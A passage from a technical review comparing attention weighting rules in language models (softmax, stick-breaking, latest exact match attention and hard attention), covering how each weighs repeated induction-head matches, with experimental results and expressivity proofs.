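| GLA, matching on one token only | 15.65 | 15.54 | 0.7% |

The transformer gained the most, about 0.07 nats per token, although it could have learned such heads by itself. So at this scale, training apparently doesn't produce all the matching heads a transformer could use.

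Akyürek and colleagues didn't test fixed heads that copy the latest match, and such heads might have helped just as much as those that count. The gain therefore doesn't show that counting suits ordinary text better than copying. The comparison within GLA is more informative about the matching rule, since longer matches nearly quadrupled the reduction in perplexity.

In a successor, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) made a built-in induction head the core of a whole model. They wanted a language model whose predictions people can trace to particular passages in the context. The head combines exact matching on several tokens with fuzzy matching, which uses a neural network's measure of similarity. The model improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models and significantly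 narrowed the gap with large language models. These results, like those for the n-gram heads, show how much a model can gain from finding good matches, but they don't test how to weight those matches.

### How stick-breaking attention favours late matches

*Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (Tan, Courville and colleagues, 2024) replaced softmax in every head with a rule that works backwards from the current position. The head starts with a stick of length 1. At each earlier position, it breaks off a fraction of what remains, and the length of that piece is the position's attention weight.

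The fraction, or gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the attention score s_i:

g_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_i))

The weight of position i is then

a_i = g_i × product of (1 − g_k) over all positions k between i and the current position

In stick-breaking attention, a high gate at a late match leaves little weight for earlier ones. An early match can't reduce the weight of a later one, because the formula for the later position's weight doesn't include the earlier match's score. Under softmax, by contrast, each additional old match reduces the weight of all the others.

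Take the continuations B, B, B, C again, and suppose that all four matches have the same gate and all other positions have a gate of 0:

| Gate at each match | Weight on C | Weight on the three Bs | Unused | B's share of the weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.063 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.244 | 0.656 | 71% |

Equal scores therefore produce a recency bias whose strength depends on the value of the scores. The head copies the latest match when the gates are high, but as the gates get lower, B's share approaches the 75% that counting would give it.

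The head can count exactly, but only if the scores are unequal. For example, four matches each get a weight of 1/4 if the gate is 1 at the first match, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and 1/4 at the fourth. The key at each match would then have to record how many times the same context had occurred before, which is unnecessary with softmax.

Stick-breaking discounts an old continuation by how many times the current token has occurred since, whereas a penalty such as ALiBi discounts it by distance. Positions with a gate of 0 do not reduce the weight on earlier positions, so the weights in the table are the same whether the matches are ten tokens apart or a thousand.

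The weights also don't have to sum to one. A head without a match can leave the whole stick unused, so it doesn't need an attention sink. With a gate of 0.1, four matches use 34% of the stick and forty use 99%, so the total weight reflects the number of observations. A softmax head can't provide this information without a sink. In one variant, Tan and colleagues gave the unused part to a learned vector, which could serve the same purpose as the beginning-of-sequence token in the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues.

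In practice, gates at non-matching positions are small but not zero, and they add up over long distances. A hundred positions with a gate of 0.01 each use up 63% of the stick before the head reaches a match behind them. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, measured this leakage in small models trained to recall 8 pairs of tokens. When tested on 4,096 pairs, three of these models had recall accuracies of 0%, 23% and 9%. When Brösamle set every gate below 0.1 to zero, without further training, all three scored above 90%.

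### Recalling values that change

Tan and colleagues tested the two kinds of attention on a task where only the latest value is correct. Each sequence first assigns values to variables. When a variable appears again, the model has to give its current value, and the sequence then assigns the variable a new value.

They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of 768 tokens. Softmax models could do the task with up to 128 variables, and stick-breaking models with up to 192, the largest number tested. The softmax models used rotary position encoding, a standard method that makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The stick-breaking models had no position encoding.

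Attention maps from a smaller pair of models, trained with 16 variables, show the difference. In one example, the variable E was set to 3 and later to 2. When E came up again, the softmax head attended to the old 3 and the stick-breaking head to the 2. Pretrained models made the same kind of error as the softmax head when a key had been given several values in succession. Tan and colleagues caution that rotary encoding may work less well in such a small model, so a larger softmax model might not make this mistake.

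The task rewards copying the latest match and penalises counting, so a design with a built-in recency bias should do well. Ordinary text is a fairer test. Tan and colleagues trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter language models with each kind of attention on the same data. On Wikipedia text, stick-breaking lowered perplexity from 13.8 to 13.4 in the smaller model and from 11.3 to 10.8 in the larger one. It also raised average scores on eight standard language tests by 0.7 and 0.8 points, respectively.

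These gains are modest, and training was slower, at 21 billion tokens a day instead of 29.5 billion. We also can't credit the gains to the recency bias alone, because stick-breaking changed how the models represent order and let heads attend to nothing. But the results show that a model can predict ordinary text well with a recency bias in every head, at least when training can adjust how strong that bias is.

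### Attention to the latest exact match only

Brösamle's design, latest exact match attention (LEMA), removes that flexibility. Each query and key is a list of 64 numbers, and the model rounds every number to +1 or −1. A head attends to the latest earlier position whose key is identical to the query and gives it a weight of 1. If there is no such position, the head outputs zero.

The head has a fixed weighting rule but learns its matching rule, because training still determines which contexts produce identical keys. A head can give two different tokens the same key, or the same token different keys after different words.

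LEMA heads are designed to speed up generation from long texts. A softmax head compares each query with every stored key, which takes longer as the text grows. A LEMA head can keep its keys in a dictionary data structure and look up a single entry. When a key occurs again, the new value overwrites the old one, so a single head can't recover how often each continuation occurred.

The exact rule is hard to train because a small change in a query usually doesn't change which position it selects. Brösamle therefore started with a form of stick-breaking attention and gradually made it stricter. By the end of training, the gate was 0.99995 at an exact match and at most 0.00005 elsewhere, which is almost the same as selecting the latest match. In a two-layer model trained to recall pairs of tokens, this method produced the usual induction circuit.

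### A key with four different continuations

Brösamle then tested how the recall models handle conflicts. Each of 64 keys appeared four times, followed by a different token each time, with all the pairs in random order. Each key then appeared once more. In training, every key had had only one continuation. The comparison included gated DeltaNet, another model with a state of fixed size. The models gave the four continuations these average probabilities, with the third column rounded more coarsely:

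| Model | First | Second | Third | Latest | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| Softmax transformer | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.17 | 0.528 | 0.258 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.093 | 0.138 | 0.16 | 0.233 | 0.377 |
| Counting alone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 |

LEMA's result follows from its definition, provided the model uses the induction circuit, but the softmax result is more surprising. The softmax models spread their predictions over several continuations, but they were far from counting, since 71% of the probability they gave to the four continuations went to the latest. Softmax transformers trained on random Markov chains learned to count, so softmax itself doesn't determine the rule. In the recall task, training never rewarded one way of weighting several matches over another, and the models developed a strong recency bias.

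Sequence length may have affected the result too. The softmax models had trained on sequences of up to 193 tokens, but the test sequences were 577 tokens long. Transformers with rotary encoding often do badly on sequences much longer than those in training, which could explain some of the probability the models assigned to unrelated tokens.

### Language models that copy only the latest match

Brösamle also trained LEMA language models with 29 to 834 million parameters on educational web pages and compared them with softmax transformers of the same sizes. The table gives the loss in nats per token for all but the smallest size. The last column is an estimate of how large a softmax model has the same loss as the LEMA model:

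| Parameters | Softmax loss | LEMA loss | Softmax model with the same loss as LEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 3.256 | 3.545 | 44 million |
| 162 million | 2.968 | 3.194 | 90 million |
| 309 million | 2.759 | 2.945 | 174 million |
| 525 million | 2.620 | 2.777 | 292 million |
| 834 million | 2.506 | 2.657 | 456 million |

The LEMA models perform as well as softmax models with 55% to 57% as many parameters. This does not necessarily mean that ignoring all but the latest match wastes almost half the model.

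However, an experiment shows that favouring recent matches isn't what makes the LEMA models worse. Brösamle trained a 77-million-parameter model with ordinary stick-breaking attention, which has the same recency bias but uses unrounded queries and keys. Its loss was 3.189, slightly lower than the softmax model's 3.256. Three softmax runs of that size differed by only 0.002, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, though there was only one stick-breaking run.

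The LEMA model's loss was 0.356 higher than the stick-breaking model's. Unlike the stick-breaking model, LEMA rounds its queries and keys, requires them to be identical, and gives all the weight to one position. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. A stick-breaking head can spread its attention over several matches, so part of the gap could come from losing that ability. To test this, one could keep unrounded queries and keys but give all the weight to the latest position that scores above a threshold.

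There is good evidence that difficulties in training explain some of the gap:

- When a 77-million-parameter model used the exact rule from the start of training, no query ever found a matching key, and the final loss was 5.497.
- In the largest LEMA model, 56 of the 576 heads never found a match.
- Shortening the keys from 64 numbers to 16, which makes identical keys more likely, lowered the 77-million-parameter model's loss from 3.545 to 3.481.
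- Training on five times as much text lowered that model's overall loss but made it worse at recalling repeated pairs.

### When the latest continuation is wrong

Brösamle's tests on web text also show where copying the latest match fails. The tests measured the loss on the second token of rare word pairs that had already occurred in the document. The main test left out cases where a different token had since followed the first token, so copying the latest match always gave the right answer.

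A second test included those cases. In one document, "Jazz" was followed first by "Pianists", then more than 12,000 tokens later by "Exercises", and shortly after that by "Pianist". In the last case, copying what followed the previous "Jazz" gives "Exercises", which is wrong. Counting matches on "Jazz" alone would split the probability between "Pianists" and "Exercises", and a longer match or the topic might help decide between them.

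Such conflicts became more common with distance, rising from 16% of cases when the earlier occurrence of the pair was fewer than 128 tokens back to 72% when it was 8,000 to 16,000 tokens back. Brösamle selected cases where an older continuation was right, so these figures don't estimate how often the latest continuation is wrong in general. But they show that a model recalling a pair from far back often has to pass over a more recent alternative.

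To measure how much each model used the earlier occurrences, Brösamle replaced them with random tokens and compared the losses. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrences lowered the largest LEMA model's loss by 2.1 nats in the test without conflicts, but by only 0.9 nats in the test with them. For gated DeltaNet, the reductions were 0.7 and 0.3 nats. The softmax transformer's predictions also worsened more steeply with distance when there were conflicts. Conflicts therefore make recall harder for all three models. LEMA still benefited somewhat from the earlier occurrences, which is possible if some of its keys record more context than a single token.

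### What each weighting rule can compute

Other studies examine what a transformer could compute under each rule, regardless of what training produces. They often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. If several positions tie, average-hard attention divides the weight equally among them, and unique-hard attention selects one.

D'Angelo and colleagues describe earlier analyses of induction heads as using the hard-attention limit, in which the head's prediction reduces to counting. The prediction reduces to counting only in the average-hard version of that limit. If the head selected one of the tied matches, it would copy instead.

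Averaging makes counting possible because an average over yes-or-no values is a proportion. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, prove this for ordinary softmax attention. Suppose a head attends equally to the beginning-of-sequence token and the i tokens so far, and the value is 1 at positions with some property and 0 elsewhere. If C positions have the property, the head outputs C/(i + 1). A transformer can compare two counts by using two such heads, since their outputs have the same denominator. For example, it can check whether a text has as many closing brackets as opening ones.

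A head that selects a single position receives only one of those values. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists uniform averaging as something softmax and average-hard attention can do but unique-hard attention can't. Adding more heads doesn't fully solve the problem. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that transformers whose heads always select the first tied position can't determine whether more than half the digits in a string are 1s, even with unlimited numerical precision. A model that writes out intermediate steps can instead keep a running total in its text. Brösamle proves that LEMA transformers can simulate an idealised computer in this way.

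The choice between the first and the latest match also matters. Jerad and colleagues compare the two for transformers with fixed numerical precision, no position encoding, and heads that can attend only to earlier positions.

Heads that select the latest match can do everything that heads selecting the first match can. One layer marks every position that has a match somewhere before it, and the next layer finds the first match because it is the only match without a mark. The reverse isn't possible, because heads that select the first match can't find the previous token at every position, however ties are arranged. A head that selects the latest match can do this if all earlier positions tie, but the same tie would always send a head that selects the first match to the start of the text.

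Brösamle's recall models rely on this advantage. They have no position encoding, yet their first layer has to find the previous token to build the induction circuit. In the list of pairs, the first token of every pair produces the same key, and the second token of almost every pair produces a query identical to that key. The latest match for such a second token is therefore the token directly before it. A softmax head without position information would give all those first tokens equal weight.

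Jerad and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, softmax attention is as powerful as attention that selects the first match and strictly weaker than attention that selects the latest. With unlimited precision, by contrast, averaging over ties is more powerful than selecting one position. Fixed precision limits counting because a head can't distinguish very similar proportions in a long text.

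They suggest this explains why transformers struggle with flip-flop, the simplest form of copying the latest match, in which the model has to recall the symbol that followed the most recent "write" instruction. The proof doesn't apply directly to most language models, because they have position encodings. Jerad and colleagues propose that encodings with a recency bias, such as ALiBi, help because they approximate selecting the latest match. Yang and colleagues describe how a softmax head can do this by adding a very small position-dependent bonus to its scores, just enough to break ties.
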